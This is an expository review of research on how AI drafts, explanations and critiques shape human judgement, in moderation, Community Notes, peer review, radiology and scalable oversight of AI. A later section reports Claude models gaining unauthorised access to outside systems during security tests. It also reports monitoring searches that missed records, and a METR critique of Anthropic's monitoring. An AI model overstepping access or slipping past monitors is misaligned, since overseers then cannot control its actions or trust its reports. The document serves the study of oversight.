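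Accuracy didn't change, even on posts with planted errors. This is limited evidence against anchoring, because only the harmless posts, a tenth of the total, could reveal over-reliance. Another tenth broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation, and a moderator who believed that explanation would still have given the correct verdict, "violation". The screen also described every post as reported for potential harm, even in the block without explanations, so the experiment can't show how that message affects verdicts.

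People produced the explanations because the best published model for the task had an F1 score of only 0.53. The time saved therefore reflects what good highlights could achieve, which the software of 2024 would not have matched.

### Explanations for crowdworkers

Crowdworkers know the rules less well and may benefit more from help. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 of them to moderate 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten only looked toxic. For each post, the workers chose one of four actions, from allowing it to blocking it. One group had no help, and a second saw only the name of the group the post targeted. A third saw a short explanation of what the post implied, written by GPT-3.5, and a fourth saw one written by two of the researchers.

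| Posts | No help | GPT-3.5's explanations | Experts' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 44.1% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
| Only looked toxic | 56.0% | 53.9% | 63.7% |
| All 30 posts | 61.8% | 61.8% | 66.5% |

The experts' explanations raised workers' accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4. But GPT-3.5's explanations lowered accuracy on posts that only looked toxic, and they did not improve accuracy overall. One post joked that a dating site and a family-history site are the same thing in Alabama. GPT-3.5 described it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites, and 39.8% of workers who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those without help.

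The 7.2 points that the experts' explanations added are probably close to the most this kind of help could achieve, since the researchers who wrote them already knew the right answers. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues reduced the four actions to toxic or not toxic, workers who had read a correct expert explanation of a subtly toxic post still got it wrong 36% of the time. The results come from just ten posts of each kind.

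Explanations raised the crowdworkers' median time from about 11 to 15 seconds per post, while highlights made the professionals faster. The formats and posts also differed, so expertise may not explain the difference. Even so, a platform's trained staff may not gain as much accuracy as the crowdworkers did, and untrained people may not be as steady as Snapchat's moderators.

### One suggested category or arguments for several

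Under the Digital Services Act, users who report a post must explain why they consider it illegal, which can mean matching it to a legal category. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of a reporting form on 450 members of the public in Germany, 150 per version. Each person saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law. One version offered no AI help, another highlighted a single legal category with a reason, and the third gave arguments for and against several categories. In both AI versions, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

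| What people saw | Right category when the AI was right | Right category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggested category | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The 28-point gap when the AI was wrong is large, and it arose even though the researchers gave the wrong category the stronger case on those posts and sometimes supplied only placeholder text for the others. The arguments helped most when the wrong category was legally close to the right one, and less when it was irrelevant, since people often noticed that error anyway. The arguments also slowed people down, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the AI was right.

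Which form is better depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a fraction *a* of cases, the table implies an accuracy of (46.0 + 40.7*a*)% with one suggestion and (74.0 + 8.0*a*)% with arguments. These are equal when the AI is right about 86% of the time. Above that, the single suggestion would do better, although its 4.7-point lead when the AI was right could be due to chance. In a queue of cases too difficult for automatic removal, the AI may well be right less than 86% of the time.

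The main accuracy tests compared only the two groups with AI help, so they don't show whether either group did better than people working alone. All three groups wrote reasons of about the same quality. Among people whose AI had suggested an overly broad category, 92% of those shown arguments and 81% of those shown a single suggestion chose a severe penalty for the post, though this difference may also be due to chance. Choosing a better category therefore didn't make people's reports better argued or more proportionate.

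### Less exposure to disturbing material

Reading abuse all day can cause anxiety, burnout and trauma. Software that removes the most blatant posts spares moderators from reading them, although reviewers' standards may shift once the clear cases are gone. Another approach is to grey or blur images, which improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate in earlier experiments described by Park and colleagues.

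They ran a similar experiment on text, in which 80 people moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. For some participants, the software covered the name of the group under attack. For others, it replaced offensive phrases with milder ones written by a language model. A third group saw both changes and could click to see the original words, and a control group saw the comments unchanged.

In interviews, participants described the changes as a buffer that gave them time to prepare, but surveys found no difference in fatigue or negative emotion. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group, and the two groups with milder wording found slightly more of the hateful comments. People who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe. On a platform where severity determines the penalty, a reviewer who never sees the original would be basing the penalty on the model's wording instead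 of the author's.

### Drafted replies to hate speech

Some non-governmental organisations answer hateful posts instead of asking for their removal. Their trained operators write *counter-narratives*, calm replies based on facts and arguments. In an earlier project, each reply took an expert about eight minutes. For *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (2020), Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, draft 2,700 pairs of hateful statements and replies. Five experts then accepted, edited or discarded each pair in a sample. Some drafts went directly to the experts, while others first had to pass either two non-expert readers or a classifier.

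| Screening before the experts | Drafts passed on | Share of these that experts kept | Expert time per reply | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45% | 76 s | 3.56 |
| Two readers, lenient standard | 33% | 54% | 72 s | 4.31 |
| Classifier | 40% | 63% | 68 s | 4.48 |
| Two readers, strict standard | 10% | 72% | 49 s | 5.70 |

Drafting saved the experts a great deal of time under every arrangement, but stricter screening by the readers discarded many usable replies. Experts kept about 45 of every 100 unscreened drafts. The strict screen passed only ten of every 100, and experts kept about seven of those, giving a precision of 72% and a recall of roughly 16%. These figures are rough because each row is based on about 100 drafts. The readers spent nearly 12 minutes on each draft that passed, longer than an expert had needed to write a reply.

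The last column measures how often word sequences recur. Replies written by experts alone scored 2.72. Strict screening increased repetition because two readers agree most easily on a reply that suits almost any post, such as "This is not true." The classifier also favoured generic replies, such as "Evidence please?", when tuned for very high precision, so Tekiroğlu and colleagues chose a version that balanced precision and recall.

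Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, went further by training GPT-2 on the corrected replies before using it to generate more. Their reviewers were three student interns with two weeks of training. Over four rounds, the share of drafts they kept rose from 37% to 61%, and the drafts needed less editing. But the acceptance rate didn't show that the replies were also becoming more repetitive and adding less new content, or that some of the groups targeted by hate speech were beginning to disappear from the dataset.

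The reviewers did check the drafts. One changed GPT-2's claim that hate crimes were "down to 28 percent" to say that they had almost doubled. But they were told to edit as little as possible, and in every round GPT-2 introduced more new words than they did. Like the workers who checked *WANLI* one pair at a time, they had little reason to notice what was missing from the whole collection. Variety returned when the researchers changed GPT-2's training or prompts, for instance by specifying the target group or adding material from online debates. The balance between groups recovered almost fully, but a smaller share of drafts needed no editing. Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, later had experts edit whole machine-written conversations in a similar way.

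### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes are short, sourced corrections that appear under misleading posts on X. Volunteers write and rate them, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, with only people rating them. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. At first, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to a Tow Center analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026, one system based on the Grok models, the Community Writer, was writing 52% of the notes that X showed, as its developers report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

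Volume and speed have increased substantially. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in about a year. When the Community Writer and another author both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. It also used only 22% of all ratings, which matters because raters are volunteers.

People decide which notes X shows, but models limit which of the Community Writer's notes people can rate. One model selects posts that are likely to earn a helpful note. Grok models then write drafts, and further models reject the weak ones. Once a note is published, another model can delete it after as few as three ratings if it predicts that the note will fail. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The first model selected 17% of them, and the Grok models drafted notes for 76,787. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and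 raters found a note helpful on 946 of these.

Miller and colleagues can estimate some of what the selection loses, because volunteers may still write about any post. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which X showed a human-written note. After the selection model removed the posts it classified as unpromising, 55.8% remained. Part of this loss is deliberate, since a post that few people see is unlikely to attract enough ratings. The estimate leaves out misleading posts that volunteers also overlooked, which a random sample could include.

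This check depends on people continuing to write notes unprompted. Among posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI-written proposal, so volunteers still find things that the AI writers don't. Another 42% had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues interpret this as people seeing the AI's note, finding it helpful and deciding not to write their own. But the counts would also fit if nobody would have written about those posts anyway, or if an early AI note had discouraged people from investigating for themselves.

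Raters seem to like AI-written notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, and the advantage shrank towards both political extremes. Yet X showed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes. These ratings are not fully independent, because what someone learns from one note may affect how they judge the next. They also measure helpfulness, and a note can seem helpful without being correct.

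In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft, people rate it and suggest changes, and the system decides which changes to make. De, Slaughter and colleagues examined 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The system was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. Ratings improved most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, though this is a correlation based on 285 revisions. X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, and De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a main cause.

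## How AI-assisted oversight of AI loses human judgement

Volunteers who correct Grok's drafts on X improve one note at a time. AI developers also use human judgements to train and supervise the models themselves. Some people rate or correct a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they approved more likely. Others read records of what a model did and decide whether it misbehaved. These judgements are valuable because they can contain information the model did not supply. If a person marks an answer as correct only because the model gave it, training on that mark reinforces any mistake in the answer.

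People can't do all of this work unaided, because models produce more than anyone could read and attempt problems that few people can check. *Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods that use AI to help people supervise AI work they could not check alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible "dependency trap", in which developers want AI to help in fields where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgement to know whether they can rely on the AI there.

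### How many judgements a panel is worth

Asking several people protects against one person's mistakes only to the extent that the others don't make the same ones. Statisticians express this as an *effective number* of judgements:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *ρ* is 0 if one reviewer's error on an item doesn't help predict whether the others erred, and 1 if all of them err on exactly the same items. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each reviewer's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* errors has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent errors has variance *σ*²/*m*. The effective number of reviewers is the *m* that makes these variances equal.

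Five reviewers are equivalent to about 3.6 independent reviewers at a correlation of 0.1, and to about 1.5 at 0.6. Adding people soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, that limit is about 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated the majority of 100 human labels per pair as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had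 been independent.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected, but the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent models on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers.

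For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels per item and estimated an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on three datasets. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it ignores any habits that particular people share. The annotators also didn't see a model's answer, so the figure doesn't apply to ten people correcting the same draft.

A panel of AI judges can be useful even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products sold online. Their errors correlated at 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still did better than any single member. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families, so adding a new prompt helped less than adding a new model.

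### Why agreement can rise while information falls

Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions without help, and each is wrong on 15% of them, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on about 75% of the questions, and their majority vote is wrong on 2.7%.

Now suppose all five see the same model's drafts, and 10% of the drafts are wrong. Each person accepts every correct draft and half of the wrong ones, independently of the others.

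| | Without drafts | With the same drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's error rate | 15% | 5% |
| Agreement between two people | 75% | 95% |
| Effective number of the five | 5 | 1.7 |
| Error rate of the majority vote | 2.7% | 5% |

Each person has become more accurate, and the group agrees more, but its majority vote is wrong nearly twice as often. Each person has an even chance of accepting a wrong draft, so the majority also has an even chance of accepting it. The vote of five people is no more accurate than one person's answer.

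How an organisation combines the answers also matters. Nobody in this example rejects a correct draft, so a single objection means the draft is wrong. If every disputed draft went to a further check that was always right, the only remaining errors would be the wrong drafts that all five people accepted, which make up 0.3% of the questions. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real reviewers reject some correct drafts and tend to miss the same difficult errors.

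The share of drafts that reviewers approve is just as hard to interpret. It can rise because the model makes fewer mistakes, because its mistakes have become harder to notice, or because reviewers have stopped looking closely. Scoring the model against the approved labels doesn't show which explanation is right, because when reviewers follow the drafts, their labels inflate the model's score, as in the experiment by Schroeder's team.

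### How accepted errors return as approved answers

Corrected drafts are a cheap source of training data. A developer can train the next model on them and the next filter on the reviewers' verdicts. Any error the reviewers accepted then enters the training data as a correct answer.

An invented example shows what this can do over several rounds. Suppose that 6% of the first model's drafts contain obvious errors and another 4% contain subtle ones, so 10% are wrong in total. Reviewers accept a fifth of the drafts with obvious errors and nine tenths of those with subtle errors. They never change a correct draft, and each new model makes exactly the errors that remain in its training data.

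| Round | Drafts that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Drafts approved | Final answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 52% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 28% | 98.7% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 15% | 99.5% | 3.0% |

The loop improves the model, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors each round. They are as careful as before, but they miss more because a growing proportion of the remaining errors are subtle. By the third round, the drafts match the corrected answers 99.5% of the time, so a test based on those answers would miss about 85% of the model's errors.

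A filter trained on the same verdicts could make things worse by learning to treat drafts with subtle errors as correct. It would then send fewer of these drafts to reviewers, who would lose even their one-in-ten chance of catching each error in the drafts it held back.

Real models copy their training data imperfectly, and they are more likely to learn consistent mistakes, such as those from a shared draft, than scattered ones.

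Researchers have measured parts of this loop. Classifiers trained on the labels from Epping's blood-cell experiment missed many cancerous cells, as the human labellers had, although the experiment involved no drafts. Fanton's retrained GPT-2 wrote more repetitive replies even as reviewers accepted more of them. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that AI critics had found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". This confirms that approved errors reach training data, but doesn't show how much harm they did.

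In some fields, nobody can establish the right answer, even later. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true of much scientific reviewing, because nobody can verify a paper's novelty or future importance at the time of the decision. AI reviewers trained on past reviews would learn the inconsistent standards of the people who wrote them. The paper argues this without measuring it, but it identifies a case in which more careful correction would not be enough to stop the loop.

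### Checking a model's answer with the model's help

Few of a model's errors would enter the loop if people could reliably find them when given time and guidance. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could do this, using 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 had chosen the right answer 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

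For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and gave new probabilities. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, before giving their final probabilities. One group also received research guidance, a set of six questions GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

The group with guidance was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no better answers than trusting the model. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%, but this pattern did not appear among the other 39.

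Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something, but not enough to lower their confidence in the wrong answers. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One person who had become surer of a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

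Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so a small rise in confidence can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The confidence of someone who starts at 75% should rise to 78% if they find no contradiction and fall to 43% if they find one. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to 71%. In the experiment it rose, which supports the researchers' view that people gave too much weight to evidence that fitted the answer they had already seen. With only 12 wrong answers, however, misleading online material about those particular questions could explain some of the rise.

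The guidance was also only moderately useful. Specialists read the six suggested questions for each of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and judged that, on average, 39% of the questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. Some of the useful questions would have taken a long time to research. Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the list may have led people to work through it mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

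The experiment tested simple methods on two-option questions with people who were not experts, and the paper states that little can be concluded from its null results about the promise of scalable oversight in general. More elaborate methods, such as a debate over several rounds, might do better, and so might expert judges. The experiment also had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from seeing it.

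An earlier experiment by the same team gives some reason for optimism. In it, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with a language model. Half had only the chat and were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. The other half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and were right 73% of the time. The longer version of the paper reports that these arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, much as arguments for several legal categories helped people in Germany who were reporting illegal posts. The two versions of the paper differ on whether the model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

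### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a different pattern for one of the two question sets, which tested factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

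One explanation is that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, including nine that the model got wrong. Together they score 79, even though the person never found a flaw in the model's reasoning. If a better model gets 90 right, including all 30 that the person knows, the person adds nothing and the pair also scores 90.

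The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this. Harder questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, even if cross-examination helped. The second set of questions, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, showed no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. People could seldom have relied on what they already knew in that task, so the explanation fits both results. The explanation is enough to show that a team can outperform both its members without real scrutiny of the model.

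Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight methods with simply deferring to a model that gives the answer it considers right. Earlier experiments found that debate between two AI systems helped judges more than advice from a single system, but the single system had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Deferring to such an adviser works badly, even though deference works well when the adviser is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who were simply shown a leading model's answer. The DeepMind fact-checking experiment came close to such a result on the sentences its model was least sure of, where people did better with evidence alone than with the model's reasoning and verdict.

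### AI critics that help people find errors

An AI critic gives a person a specific claim to check rather than just an answer to accept. In the best-known early success, at OpenAI in 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4-based critic on programs containing bugs that people had inserted, and rewarded critiques that identified those bugs. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. Raters also preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time for mistakes that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code.

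The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they contributed by rejecting its false claims. They could do this because a programmer can often check an alleged bug by reading the relevant line or running the program. The freelancers in Recchia's experiment had no equally quick way to test a claim about surgery. Much stronger models have since replaced the GPT-4 critic, so its detection rate is weak evidence of what critics can do today.

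For its 2025 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICLR tested an AI critic on a much larger scale, in a randomised trial where the system commented on reviews that people had already written. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews and that 27% of the reviewers who received comments updated their review. Because the comments came afterwards, they could not have influenced which strengths and weaknesses reviewers noticed first. However, an update doesn't show that a review improved. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a study of reviewers' experiences with this system, cites research in which people accepted supportive or optional suggestions more readily than direct corrections, so the wording may affect how often people make changes.

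The AAAI conference went further and provided complete AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day, and that 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers were favourable overall. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. However, they also thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues and contain technical errors. The survey measured opinions, and an author who receives a detailed review may rate it highly without knowing what it missed.

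### How a shared critique can steer reviewers

An AI review can raise points that people missed and still reduce the variety of points that a group of reviewers raises. Baumann and colleagues generated AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and compared them with the human reviews. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 in content and wording, compared with 0.81 for human reviews, where 1 means identical. The AI reviewers also reused questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase of that kind appeared in even 1% of the papers' human reviews.

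Scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the average human score predicted acceptance better than the AI scores did. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the AI scores about 71% of the time.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality. The committee members who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have given more weight to those that seemed human. The difference in similarity was also much smaller among the reviews the conference actually received. Similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for those a detection program had labelled as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest.

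Baumann and colleagues distinguish scattered errors from shared ones. Human reviewers have many biases, which differ from person to person and partly cancel out when a committee combines several reviews. But a bias in one widely used model affects every paper it reviews. Baumann and colleagues also worry that if people read AI output before writing their own reviews, those reviews will become more alike, although they did not test this.

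Wang and colleagues give a small example of what losing human judgement might look like. They had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique, without a score, of a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. Four researchers read the critique and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Two of the researchers had not looked at the paper itself, so anything the critique left out could not have affected their scores.

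The team suggests, as one possible explanation, that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored people to a borderline score. The study covered a single paper, the two groups were made up of different people, and nobody scored the paper under the same conditions without the critique. All four researchers found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought it had made their work better and one thought it had made their work worse. When ChatGPT scored the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8 and flagged no faults in the critique, although it had flagged at least one in each of the four human reviews.

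A larger experiment could separate these explanations. NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, randomly assigned participating reviewers to work on each paper without AI, with an AI assistant and little guidance, or with an assistant and more structured guidance. Senior committee members assess the reviews without knowing what help the reviewer had, which will show whether assistance improves individual reviews. Reviews can become more alike even as each one improves, so to test for that the organisers would have to compare several assisted reviews of the same paper with several unassisted ones.

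### Monitors that flag AI behaviour for review

Developers also supervise the AI systems they use inside their own companies. These systems leave far too many records for people to read, so a program usually selects suspicious activity for closer inspection. The appendix on monitoring in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates monitoring after a model has acted, such as automated checks of past activity, from measures that can stop an action before it takes effect, such as review of proposed code changes, restricted working environments and classifiers that block certain actions. The appendix also covers how Anthropic evaluated its automated monitoring and the important limitations.

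A search of old records at Anthropic shows how such a filter can miss relevant material. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 records. An AI agent had helped to search for the relevant records and had missed some tests that also had internet access. Nothing in the first set of records could have revealed this gap. Staff noticed it in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident among the missing records.

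Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. At one minute per record, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that found only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so they may be weak evidence of how well the search detects other kinds of incident. Using one Claude model to review the records of others also carries a risk because models can share blind spots, as Goel's team found on exam-style questions.

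In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's conclusion that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

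Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They found weak arguments and inconsistencies but, like an editor who has a drafted letter and no recording of the conversation, they could not search the underlying records for incidents the report did not mention. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and its comments did not change their conclusions. They expect to work under different terms in future, after an announcement in which Anthropic described giving independent evaluators more access to information.

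## Review designs that keep a judgement independent

METR's reviewers had to start from Anthropic's account of its own models. An organisation that sets up its own review can decide what reviewers see and when. Researchers have tested several ways to get a judgement that the machine's answer hasn't influenced, and each sacrifices some time, accuracy or goodwill.

### Answering before the draft appears

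One option is for the reviewer to record an answer before the software reveals the draft. The reviewer then decides whether to change anything.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and recorded which of 33 findings were present. One group saw an AI system's answers alongside the image, and the other saw them only after recording provisional answers. The researchers treated the majority view of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists as correct.

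The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, this meant rejecting some correct answers. The radiologists who saw the AI's answer first gained only a little accuracy from following it, since they also followed its mistakes. Anchoring was minimal for life-threatening findings.

To the researchers' surprise, answering first took no longer overall, possibly because radiologists rarely revised their provisional answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, and they rated the AI as less useful. The study had only 19 people in two groups, and the researchers favoured images on which experts disagreed, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with non-experts in which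 the order made little or no difference to accuracy.

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer may anchor on their own instead. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found this drawback alongside a benefit. Twenty students with brief training searched 1,000 breast X-rays in each condition, and Kunar had added a tumour to 100 of them. A red box marked the right place for 60 of the tumours and the wrong place for 20, and the other 20 had no box. Students missed 21% of the tumours when the boxes appeared only after a first answer, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared with the image. False alarms stayed about the same. But students who answered first missed 11% of the correctly marked tumours, up from 6%.

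The better order therefore depends on how accurately the software marks tumours. If the miss rates stayed the same, students would miss equally many tumours in either order when the software correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of tumours. The exact figure depends on how the published averages weight the three kinds of tumour. With more accurate software, students would miss fewer tumours if they saw the marks from the start.

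US regulators require radiologists to read a mammogram alone before they see the computer's marks. Kunar describes an objection to this approach, based on an eye-tracking study in which people who expected marks looked at less of the image on their first pass than people who would get none. The students Kunar tested still missed fewer tumours overall when they answered before seeing the marks. But a person's first answer may understate how well they would do if they expected no help.

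Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this design with two other ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some people had to answer before they saw a simulated AI's suggestion, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it.

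These three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. The main result pools all three, so it is only indirect evidence for having people answer first. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. A company that adds such a step should therefore expect staff to complain, even if the step works.

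### Why the first answer needs its own record

If the software overwrites the reviewer's first answer when the reviewer changes it, the organisation loses most of the design's benefit. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer answers yes or no on 1,000 items, then sees a model's drafts and can switch to them.

| First answer and draft | Items | Reviewer switches to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 790 | – |
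| Both wrong | 40 | – |
| Reviewer right, draft wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Reviewer wrong, draft right | 110 | 80 |

The reviewer's error rate falls from 15% to 8.5%, below the model's 10%. The final answers agree with the drafts on 925 items. If a database holds only final answers, no one can tell the 95 items where the reviewer switched to the draft's answer from the 830 where the reviewer had reached the same answer independently.

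The first answers also help distinguish between causes of undercorrection. The reviewer accepts 55 of the 100 wrong drafts. In 40 of these, the reviewer had made the same mistake before seeing the draft, and in the other 15 the reviewer abandoned a correct answer after seeing it. Better training might help with the first group and a different display with the second. To calculate these figures, the organisation needs to know the right answers for at least a sample of items. Without them, it can still count how often reviewers initially disagree with the model and how often they then switch to its answer.

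A revision can add what the reviewer overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt*, the text-labelling project whose annotators also answered first, a senior expert then examined selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. For eight of the nine attributes, relabelling confirmed more than 90% of the earlier, routine positive labels. But the recall of those routine labels was often only about 50%, meaning that annotators had missed about half of the true cases.

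The 50% probably exaggerates how much people usually miss, because the researchers chose about twice as many texts where the model and the earlier labels disagreed as texts where they agreed. They also changed some definitions in between. Each language had one main annotator, and nobody labelled the same texts with the model's answers in view, so the project doesn't show how much difference the order made.

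### Help only when the reviewer asks

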